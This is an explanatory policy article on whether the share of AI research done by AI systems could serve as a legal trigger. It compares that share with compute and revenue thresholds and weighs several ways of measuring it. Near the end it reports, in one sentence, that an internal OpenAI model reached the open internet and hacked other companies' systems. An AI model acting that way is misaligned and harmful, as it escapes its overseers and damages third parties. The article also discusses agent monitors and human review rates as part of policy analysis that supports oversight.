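# The share of AI research done by AI as a trigger for regulation

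## How rules for advanced AI decide whom they cover

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments and evaluation. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already rely on it. Some researchers and lawmakers want governments to track each developer's automation share, the fraction of its AI research and development that AI does, and to impose legal duties such as mandatory human supervision when that share is high. This would be a new kind of rule, since the main laws on advanced AI now in force use other measures, chiefly the amount of computing used to build a model and the revenue of its developer.

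### How a model gets made, and what automating the work means

Developers of a frontier model start with ideas that might make it better than the last one, such as a change to its internal design, a new source of data, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Researchers turn each idea into code and test it in experiments much smaller than the full training run. The ideas that work go into that large run, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text by training on an enormous amount of it. Further training shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning. Then the developer tests what the model can do and where it might be dangerous.

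In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how much AI research might be automated. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs, and build datasets and training environments.

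At that time AI helped mostly with the engineering. One participant, an employee of a frontier developer, had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. By May 2026, AI had written nearly 100% of the code of two products, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. But writing code is only one task among many, and it differs from deciding what code to write.

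Automating AI research differs from automating a field like chemistry because each better model can take on more of the research that produces the next one. This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

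The loop does not necessarily lead to runaway progress, because better AI helpers add little if some other input holds research back. Some of the workshop's participants expected rapid progress towards high automation, while others expected a slower climb that levels off early, but they broadly agreed that an explosive course is possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues also describe two dangers that grow with automation even without explosive progress. People see and understand less of the research, and they have less time to react to its results.

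### The pieces of a trigger

A trigger is a measurable condition that brings a legal duty into force. It has six parts: the quantity measured, the unit it describes (usually one model or one company), the threshold, the period of measurement, the duty that follows, and whoever checks the measurement. A law with a sensible threshold can still fail because of any of the other five parts, though the threshold gets most of the attention because it is a number.

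The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a trigger for what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Training compute is the number of elementary arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for each model, and it still stands in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The count is cumulative, with no yearly reset. In its guidelines for companies, the European Commission (2025) treats a model's life as beginning with the large training run and including everything the company does to the model afterwards.

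The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The company itself makes the first check of whether a model exceeds the compute threshold, and it should estimate the compute before the large training run begins. Once it knows that the model will exceed the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

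The 10^25 threshold works as a presumption, which a company can contest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The company bears the burden of proof, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if it judges the model equivalent in capability or impact.

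### Compute, revenue and spending

Lawmakers like training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, which is roughly proportional to the product of the two. The European Commission considers compute reasonably easy for companies to estimate, but concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

American states use the same measure but set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, whose gross revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish and follow a safety framework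 as well, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Sexton notes. The policy group ARI (2026) counts three states that had passed frontier safety statutes by August 2026.

A fixed compute threshold that once picked out only frontier models covers many more over time. Sexton, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had crossed 10^25 operations by June 2025, and only a handful had crossed 10^26. He cites projections that 357 models will have crossed the lower threshold by 2030 and 239 the higher one. The Act tells the Commission to amend the European threshold when the state of the art requires it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found no commitment to make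 one.

Drafters can correct for ageing by adding a further condition, which widens a rule's coverage if joined with "or" and narrows it if joined with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) describes how SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, moved from "or" to "and". The text of May 2024 covered models above 10^26 operations or any model likely to perform as well as those did in 2024, so that small but powerful models would also be covered. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final text dropped that alternative and required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The cost condition would have kept the bill from covering ever smaller developers as computing got cheaper.

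Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), combines a computing threshold with revenue and spending thresholds "to capture very large developers". Quartz (2026) reported in June that the rules would cover models above 10^25 operations whose developers also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Eleven months earlier, the company had suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million, with $1 billion for research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The proposal has since become a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals before Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Department of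 Commerce would do part of the checking by regularly reviewing each developer and its models.

### Rules for models and rules for companies

Rules for advanced AI can base coverage on characteristics of a company, such as its revenue or research spending, or of a model, such as its training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should rely mainly on characteristics of the company.

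As part of their case, they point to o1, a model OpenAI released shortly after SB 1047 was vetoed. Much of its strength came from longer reasoning before each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less compute than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute used to answer questions had begun to matter as well as compute used in training, but the threshold counted only training compute.

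Another argument for regulating developers rather than models is that some of the danger comes from what a developer does. A developer can let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, or quietly scrap an internal safety check, without changing any property of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drug making in this respect. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through something its maker does later. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in its processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

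Supporters of rules that cover companies with large research budgets address two objections. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the spending threshold. They answer that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. The second, which they mostly accept, is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, the rules will miss the small firms that build them.

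Existing law mixes regulation of models with regulation of companies. SB 53 covers a company because of its model, but many of the law's duties concern how the company runs itself.

An automation share belongs with the company-based rules because it is a fraction of an organisation's work over a period and cannot be measured by inspecting a model. The same model might write most of the research code at one developer and tidy up documentation at another, and a single developer may use several models at once.

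Model-based rules cope badly with automated research. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that largely automates the discovery of a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model with compute below the threshold. A model-based law would have to specify whether the new model is covered because of the older model's role in its design, and whether that changes if people contributed much of the idea or if the new model goes on to find yet another design. Enforcing the law would mean reconstructing who or what invented each improvement. A company-based law avoids these questions because it covers the developer either way. The example also points to a practical weakness in compute thresholds, which catch fewer models as AI research reduces the compute that training requires.

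### What these triggers leave out

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Each earns $2 billion a year from AI and spends $4 billion on AI research. At Alder, people choose the ideas and design the experiments, while AI systems write code that engineers review. At Birch, AI agents propose the ideas, launch the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next, and the staff get a weekly summary.

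If both companies put their models on the European market and do business in California, they have the same duties under the same laws. Anthropic's thresholds would not separate them either. Research spending comes closest to the activity in question, but a dollar counts the same whether it is spent on a scientist or on the chips that run an agent. Yet the loss of understanding and of time to react, which worried Toner and colleagues, is far more pressing at Birch.

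One provision of SB 53 might reveal the difference. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A careful assessment at Birch would presumably describe the agents, but according to Kodama and Chen's account, the law does not require a figure for the share of the research they do. Toner and colleagues found the same gap across the early transparency laws, and noted that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

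### Four tests for a trigger

Whether an automation share could fill the gap depends on how well it works as a trigger. A good trigger rises and falls with the risk, can be compared across firms, is hard to game, and lets a firm know in advance whether the law covers it.

A trigger tracks risk if the quantity it measures rises when the danger does and stays low otherwise. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and Bullock and colleagues warn that such stacked proxies easily drift away from their purpose. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies and are hardly intended to track risk.

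A measure is comparable if two honest firms in the same situation would report the same number. Compute meets this standard fairly well, but less well than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to produce synthetic training data, or a stretch of training that failed and had to be restarted. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

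Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Firms can game a measure if they can change the number without changing what the law is meant to address. Bullock and colleagues consider compute harder to manipulate than other technical measures, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect firms to exploit unclear definitions to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem with triggers that name dangerous capabilities directly, because these reward developers for not looking for such capabilities.

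The greatest strength of the existing triggers is that they let developers know in advance whether they are covered. A developer plans its computing before a large run, and under SB 53 it can check where it stands from last year's accounts. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give less notice, because these tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to establish. A firm might learn only afterwards that it was covered. Even among firms that intend to comply, some will spend money on duties they do not owe, and others will break the law without knowing it.

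## What the share can mean, and what developers report

Developers can tell in advance whether a rule on automated research covers them only if lawmakers define what the automation share measures. "AI does half of our research" might mean that AI wrote half the code, accounted for half the working hours, or carried out half the projects from start to finish. These shares can differ widely. For August 2026, Anthropic reported 26% on one measure and more than 90% on another.

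Whichever fraction lawmakers choose, its numerator and denominator must both cover AI development at the same developer over the same stated period. Most published figures don't meet this condition, partly because companies start with what is easy to count. OpenAI acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because it is unclear how it relates to research progress.

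### Lines of code

The most familiar definition is the percentage of new lines of code that AI wrote in a given period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's new code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counts lines merged into the shared codebase that runs its products and systems, and traces as many of them as it can to Claude, its own model.

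Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and because the remaining lines include code that other programs, not people, generated. Company leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Sexton's figure of nearly 100% covers a single product, Claude Cowork. All three figures can be true because each is a share of a different body of code.

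The choice between counting merged code and counting all code written matters for a rule about AI research. A researcher testing an idea may have an AI write several hundred lines, run them overnight and throw them away. A count of merged code leaves those lines out, though they are more central to AI research than much of the code it includes. It also includes the software behind Anthropic's consumer products, such as the claude.ai website, which has little to do with building the next model.

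Google's figure has the same problem on a larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cited a figure of 50% for the share of Google's new code written by AI. Later that year, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as reporting that AI writes 75% or more of new code. Google also writes software for search, maps, email and phones, so a share of its new code mixes AI research with a great deal of other programming. New code may also differ from merged code, since programmers write plenty of code that they never merge.

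Even a line share confined to research code would not show who decided what the code should do. In May 2026, one Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Under that arrangement, the line share could reach 100% while people still chose every experiment. The line share also counts a line of routine formatting the same as a line that changes how a model learns, and it can rise because AI writes more, even if people write no less. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

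### Working hours

A share measured in hours covers more than programming. It is the time AI agents spend running, divided by that time plus the hours staff work. AI agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours as a workday. Agents therefore supplied 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, a share of about 76%. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than staff worked, so their share was below 50%. A law with a 50% threshold on hours would have begun to cover OpenAI sometime that summer.

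The human side of OpenAI's ratio covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build research infrastructure. The agent side covers most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change quickly. If anything, both choices make the agents' share look smaller.

The hours share mostly measures how many agents people keep running. A researcher who runs four agents throughout her eight-hour day has an hours share of 80%, whether she reads and redirects their work all day or never looks at it. OpenAI found that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, counting the helpers that agents launch.

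Anthropic has not expressed its agents' work as a share of hours, but another of its figures allows a rough estimate. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If that number held day and night, the agents ran for about five million hours a week. A hypothetical staff of 10,000 people working 40 hours each would add 400,000 hours. Agents would then account for about 93% of the total hours, while Anthropic put the share of work that Claude led that month at 26%.

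Anyone measuring the share must also choose whether to count the hours an agent works or the hours a person would have needed for the same task. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Claude's contribution is therefore about two hours by the first method and 16 to 24 hours by the second, assuming eight-hour workdays.

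Human-equivalent hours can overstate how much work employees have handed over to AI, because they include work that no one would have done without it. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have been done otherwise, yet counting it in human-equivalent hours adds four years of labour to the numerator. Clock hours, which OpenAI's ratio uses, don't require an estimate of how long a person would have taken.

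### Tasks graded by autonomy level

Autonomy levels come closer to measuring who is doing the research. The share here is the fraction of all research tasks in which AI worked at or above a chosen level. The best-known published figure uses an Epoch AI scale by Denain, Kwon and Ho, which has six levels from AL0 to AL5.

At AL0, AI plays no part. AL1 and AL2 cover lesser forms of help than AL3. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, "leads", it does most of the task from start to finish after a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At AL5, AI would identify a problem, work out what needed doing, build and test a solution, and put it into use with no person involved.

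Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding more chemistry papers to the training data makes a small model better at reasoning. An agent has collaborated if she asks it to assemble the data and checks the result, asks it for a training script and checks that, then tells it which comparisons to plot. It has led if she types in the question, finds a finished write-up the next morning, and sends it back once because the agent left out a control.

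Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. It named the result the R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation, and used its own models to do the grading.

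As of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work stood at "collaborates" or higher, which includes the 26% Claude led, so Claude collaborated without leading on roughly 64% of the work or a little more. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

A lawmaker who wanted to use this index would have to pick a level before picking a percentage. With a threshold of 50%, the same facts put Anthropic far over it at "collaborates" but only slightly more than halfway to it at "leads". The "collaborates" share also has less than ten points left to rise, so it can hardly reflect further automation, while the "leads" share has risen by about 25 points in six months and still has most of the scale left.

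Even when AI "leads" a task at AL4, by definition a person supervises it and approves the result. A law that merely required somebody to supervise such work would therefore add nothing to what the definition already requires. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require this person to understand what they approve. The 26% gives an idea of how much work Claude does from a brief instruction, but not of whether the supervisor spent a day or a minute on the result.

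Anthropic attached several caveats. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two: developers have no standard method for producing such a figure, and having AI systems evaluate work that AI systems produced carries a risk. The figure also depends on which records are used. A Slack message reflects what somebody chose to write about the work, and a researcher who reports that an agent ran the experiments overnight may not mention the hour she spent correcting its mistakes. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow the pace of development. It plans to have these measurements monitored by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of its internal risk teams.

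The index was built to inform the public. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which any of their measurements would lead to limits. A legal definition based on the index would have to specify what counts as one task and whether a ten-minute fix counts as much as a month-long project.

### Work that no person reviews

Another way to define the share is the number of changes that AI made and that took effect without human review, divided by the total number of changes. The numerator includes only changes made by AI because otherwise a firm whose programmers never checked one another's code would score 100% without using AI. The unit could equally be an experiment, or a decision to keep or drop a line of research.

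This definition is the most direct if the worry is that people lose sight of the research. The nearest figure OpenAI publishes is on how often people intervene in agents' work. An AI classifier estimated how long each task that researchers gave to agents would have taken a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

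An intervention is different from a review, though. A researcher can leave an agent alone for five hours and then read every line it wrote, or interrupt it three times and accept the result unread. Similarly, Bodkin and colleagues point out that people may step in because they understand the code or only because the output looks wrong. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

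The unreviewed share then depends on what counts as a review and who may do it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Almost nothing goes unreviewed if that counts, but the unreviewed share could be large if only human review does. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that staff produce so much more code.

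The company's monitoring of its agents shows how far the two readings can differ. An online monitor checks every action before it goes ahead, usually within seconds, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system examines transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and that about 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today reports that it flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. AI therefore monitors all of the agents' actions, while people review at most about one transcript in a million through this channel. Staff also see much of the same work in their normal jobs, so the second figure doesn't measure how much research goes unreviewed. Given the gap, though, a law would have to specify which kind of review it means.

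Bodkin and colleagues examined code and review comments from leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The amount of code increased, and the number of human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. Comments are a rough measure of review, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none, but outsiders can calculate the rate from public data without a company's help.

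### Spending, staff time and other indicators

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Several of these are shares or could be turned into shares. They think no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they recommend collecting several that can make up for each other's weaknesses.

Chan and colleagues' capital share is the part of AI research spending that goes to capital, chiefly computing, rather than to staff. It equals spending on computing divided by spending on computing and staff combined. The metric rests on the economic reasoning that when machines take over people's tasks, money that would have gone to wages goes to machines instead. That shift shows up in the accounts regardless of how anyone describes the work. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as relatively straightforward for companies to track.

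The level of the capital share is a poor guide to automation, however, because AI research uses a lot of computing whether people or agents plan it. Suppose people choose the experiments at Alder and agents choose them at Birch. If each company spends $3 billion of its $4 billion research budget on computing and the rest on staff, both have a capital share of 75%. A change in the share over several years would be a better guide, although one unusually large training run would also change it.

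A narrower version would count the computing that runs research agents but not training runs or experiments. According to OpenAI's data, in mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI output a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day to employ (an invented figure), agents make up about 23% of the combined cost for the median researcher and 78% for the one at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's own costs for running the agents are presumably lower than its customer prices, so a law would have to specify which to use.

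Researcher time allocation, another of the metrics, measures only how human researchers divide their time among activities such as writing code, designing experiments, and checking results. Chan and colleagues expect automation to move people towards verifying that experiments have been designed and run correctly. If a team that used to spend half its time writing code now spends a tenth, AI has probably taken over some of the coding. The method takes more effort than reading the accounts, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build time-tracking software for it. It also needs a comparison with an earlier period, because a team that spends a tenth of its time on code may always have done so.

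Three more of the metrics bear on the extent of automation: the number of researchers a company employs, the permissions it gives to AI systems, and its use of AI in high-stakes decisions. The last could be measured as the share of high-stakes decisions that AI made or shaped. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. If so, this share would be low at OpenAI, even though agents work three times as many hours as staff.

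Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking how a company distributes its computing among different uses. Anthropic has published such figures for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety work, as did about 12% of the computing used for research that AI itself drove. Raj notes the company's warning that computing is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, since safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing as training does. Neither percentage measures how much of the research AI did.

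Some percentages can look like automation shares but measure something else. OpenAI sorted what its agents wrote into six phases of AI research that Epoch AI distinguishes: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction, but an agent can write a plan in 200 words and then write 200,000 carrying it out. The percentages are shares of the agents' own output, so they show how agents spend their effort. They leave out human planning and therefore don't show how much of the planning agents do.

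Capability tests cause the same confusion, because they measure what AI could do if a developer let it. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither figure measures the share of research decisions that AI made at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues treat capability evaluations as early signs of what might soon be automated, and keep them separate from metrics of automation in practice.

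An automation share also differs from a speed-up. METR estimates that Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

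A collection of metrics is useful for understanding what is happening at a developer, but it is harder to turn into a trigger, because the law needs either a single number or a rule for combining several. Bodkin and colleagues raise this difficulty about the metrics of Chan and colleagues, asking what value would indicate excessive risk.

### One company in one week

Cedar, a third imaginary developer, employs 100 people in research. In one week they work a total of 4,000 hours, and Cedar's agents run for 12,000, the equivalent of about 71 agents working around the clock. The company merges 100,000 lines of research code in 1,000 changes. AI wrote 85,000 of the lines. No person reviews 300 of the changes, and AI made all 300. Staff and agents complete 200 tasks. AI leads 50 of them and shares another 130 with people who direct it closely, and people do the remaining 20 with little or no help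 from AI.

| Definition of the automation share | Fraction | Share | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines written by AI | 85,000 of 100,000 | 85% | Yes |
| Working hours supplied by agents | 12,000 of 16,000 | 75% | Yes |
| Tasks that AI led | 50 of 200 | 25% | No |
| Tasks that AI led or shared | 180 of 200 | 90% | Yes |
| Changes by AI that no person reviewed | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | No |

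If a law applied once AI did more than half of a company's research, without defining how to measure that share, a regulator could put Cedar's share at 90% and Cedar's lawyers could put it at 25%, each correctly under a different definition. Changing the threshold does little to help. All five definitions put Cedar over any threshold below 25%, and none puts it over a threshold of 90% or higher. For any threshold in between, whether the law applies to Cedar depends on the definition.

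The unit can matter as much as the definition. Cedar's unreviewed changes are 30% of all its changes. If they are fixes of ten lines each, they total 3,000 lines, or 3% of the code. If they average 200 lines, they total 60,000 lines, or 60% of the code, which puts Cedar over the threshold after all.

The definitions also respond to different events. If Cedar doubles the time its agents run to test the same code more thoroughly, the hours share rises from 75% to about 86%, even though who directs the research hasn't changed. Suppose instead that the agents' hours stay the same, but researchers hand over each of 60 shared tasks with a single instruction rather than directing it step by step. AI then leads 110 of 200 tasks, or 55%, and Cedar crosses the threshold on that definition. The share of tasks that AI led or shared stays at 90%. The line share and the hours share can also stay the same,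 since the agents may write the same code in the same time.

That second change is a step from Alder's way of working towards Birch's. The share of lines written by AI might not distinguish the two companies, since AI could write nearly all the code at both. The share of tasks that AI leads would be low at Alder and close to 100% at Birch, and the share of unreviewed changes would probably differ almost as much. However, someone has to judge whether an agent led a task or whether a glance at its output counts as a review, whereas a computer can count lines and hours.

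## What has been proposed, from reporting to binding limits

None of the main proposals for governing AI research automation would impose a duty once AI does a set percentage of the work. The mildest would have developers report how much of their research AI does, without attaching consequences to any particular figure. Others would have experts set a threshold later, and the strictest would ban AI that improves itself.

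Most of these proposals date from the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that the statement doesn't argue for its claims in detail and that its request is general enough to fit many policies.

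### Reporting without a threshold

The reporting proposal with the best-known backers is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 28 September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its first author, Alan Chan, also led *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. His many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

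The paper argues for reporting because automation could rapidly expand the AI research workforce. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, but developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more. Governments might then have months to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken years. Chan and his co-authors want auditors embedded in frontier developers, and they want governments to make developers report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they allocate research spending, and whether and how AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

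Each of these indicators is easier to interpret when they are reported together. For example, heavy automation is less alarming at a company where people still make every important decision than at one where agents make them. But the paper's summary for policymakers sets no threshold for any of the indicators. It also lists stronger measures, including a limit on how fast capabilities can grow and an option to shut down high-stakes experiments, but doesn't link them to a reported share. A government that followed the advice on reporting would therefore still have to decide how to respond to the share that companies reported.

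The closest bill in Congress is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced by Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review, and for the methods behind those estimates.

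The methods matter as much as the estimates, because the unreviewed share depends heavily on whether automated review counts as review. An evaluator who knew the methods could tell why two companies' figures differed, even if the figures were not comparable.

The bill would also require federal evaluations to test whether a new model can do AI research autonomously before its developer releases it. CAISI could then compare what AI can do with each developer's estimate of what AI already does unreviewed. If a model could run whole projects but the company still reviewed nearly everything, the unreviewed share could rise very quickly once the company changed its review policy.

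Harrigan's office has stressed that participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates for companies. This is the bill's main weakness as a source of information, because a developer with an embarrassing figure could stay out. Whitesides says that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast people are handing research over to AI, but under his bill the government would see only what participating companies agreed to show.

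Two other bills would make some reporting compulsory, though neither would require developers to report the share of research done by AI. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. As IFP describes it, a developer would have to report on a model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This requirement depends on one model's ability, so if Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, had equally capable models, both would have to report, even though only Birch has let its agents decide what to study.

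The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. IFP observes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Faster incident reports would help with that problem, but the share of AI research done by AI could rise for months without an incident to report.

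Britain is also starting with voluntary reporting. On 30 November 2026 the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer* on the use of AI to build AI, which gives a reason to care about the share: the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of systems shapes the next. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders also wrote to the prime minister that day, saying they would publish draft standards for the industry within weeks. The standards would be voluntary and would cover the transparency of automated research, the monitoring of frontier models, and risk management.

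The letter draws on figures that developers shared with AISI. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour workdays of agent work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. If each researcher also works eight hours, agents' share of total hours has risen from about a third to about 86%. AISI acknowledges that many of its statistics rest on developers' internal estimates, which outsiders often can't check.

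Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he calls on countries to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and says he will put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes on the G20 presidency in 2027. His guardrails include the ability to step in when AI goes wrong, openness from developers about risks, and checks by independent experts. None of them involves measuring how much research AI does.

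### Thresholds to be set later

IFP proposes a process for choosing thresholds. The government and developers would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and analysts would then set a threshold for each. A developer that exceeded a threshold would face incentives to move people and computing away from that research. IFP uses "pacing", the word in the employees' statement, for this conditional response.

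The resources could go to making AI more widely useful, for example by serving more customers or building applied systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They could also go to research that would make further automation safer. This is a much milder consequence than a ban. IFP argues that even deliberately paced automated research could advance far faster than AI research does today.

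CAISI would develop the thresholds as part of a set of guidelines, after taking public input from developers, chip companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs. Crossing a threshold would lead the government and developers to consider acting, but IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance. It also doesn't claim that automation already justifies shifting resources. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and the power to place its own staff inside frontier developers.

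One of IFP's arguments for naming thresholds early is that people who disagree about the future might still agree on a conditional rule. Suppose a sceptic expects AI to stall once it does about half of the research, while a worried colleague expects it to do nearly everything within three years. They could both accept special duties for any company where AI does 90% of the research. The sceptic gives up nothing, since he expects no company to reach that level, and his colleague gets the protection she wants. The percentages here are invented, as IFP gives none. The two would still have to agree on how to define the share and at what level it becomes dangerous.

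It also requires data, which IFP's plan would not guarantee. IFP would like developers to publish a long list of figures, including how often people review each type of task and how much computing power is spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. But it recommends against requiring publication by law, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. Developers could therefore withhold the figures that CAISI would need to set a sound threshold. Government staff working inside the companies might be able to obtain them, if the companies let them in.

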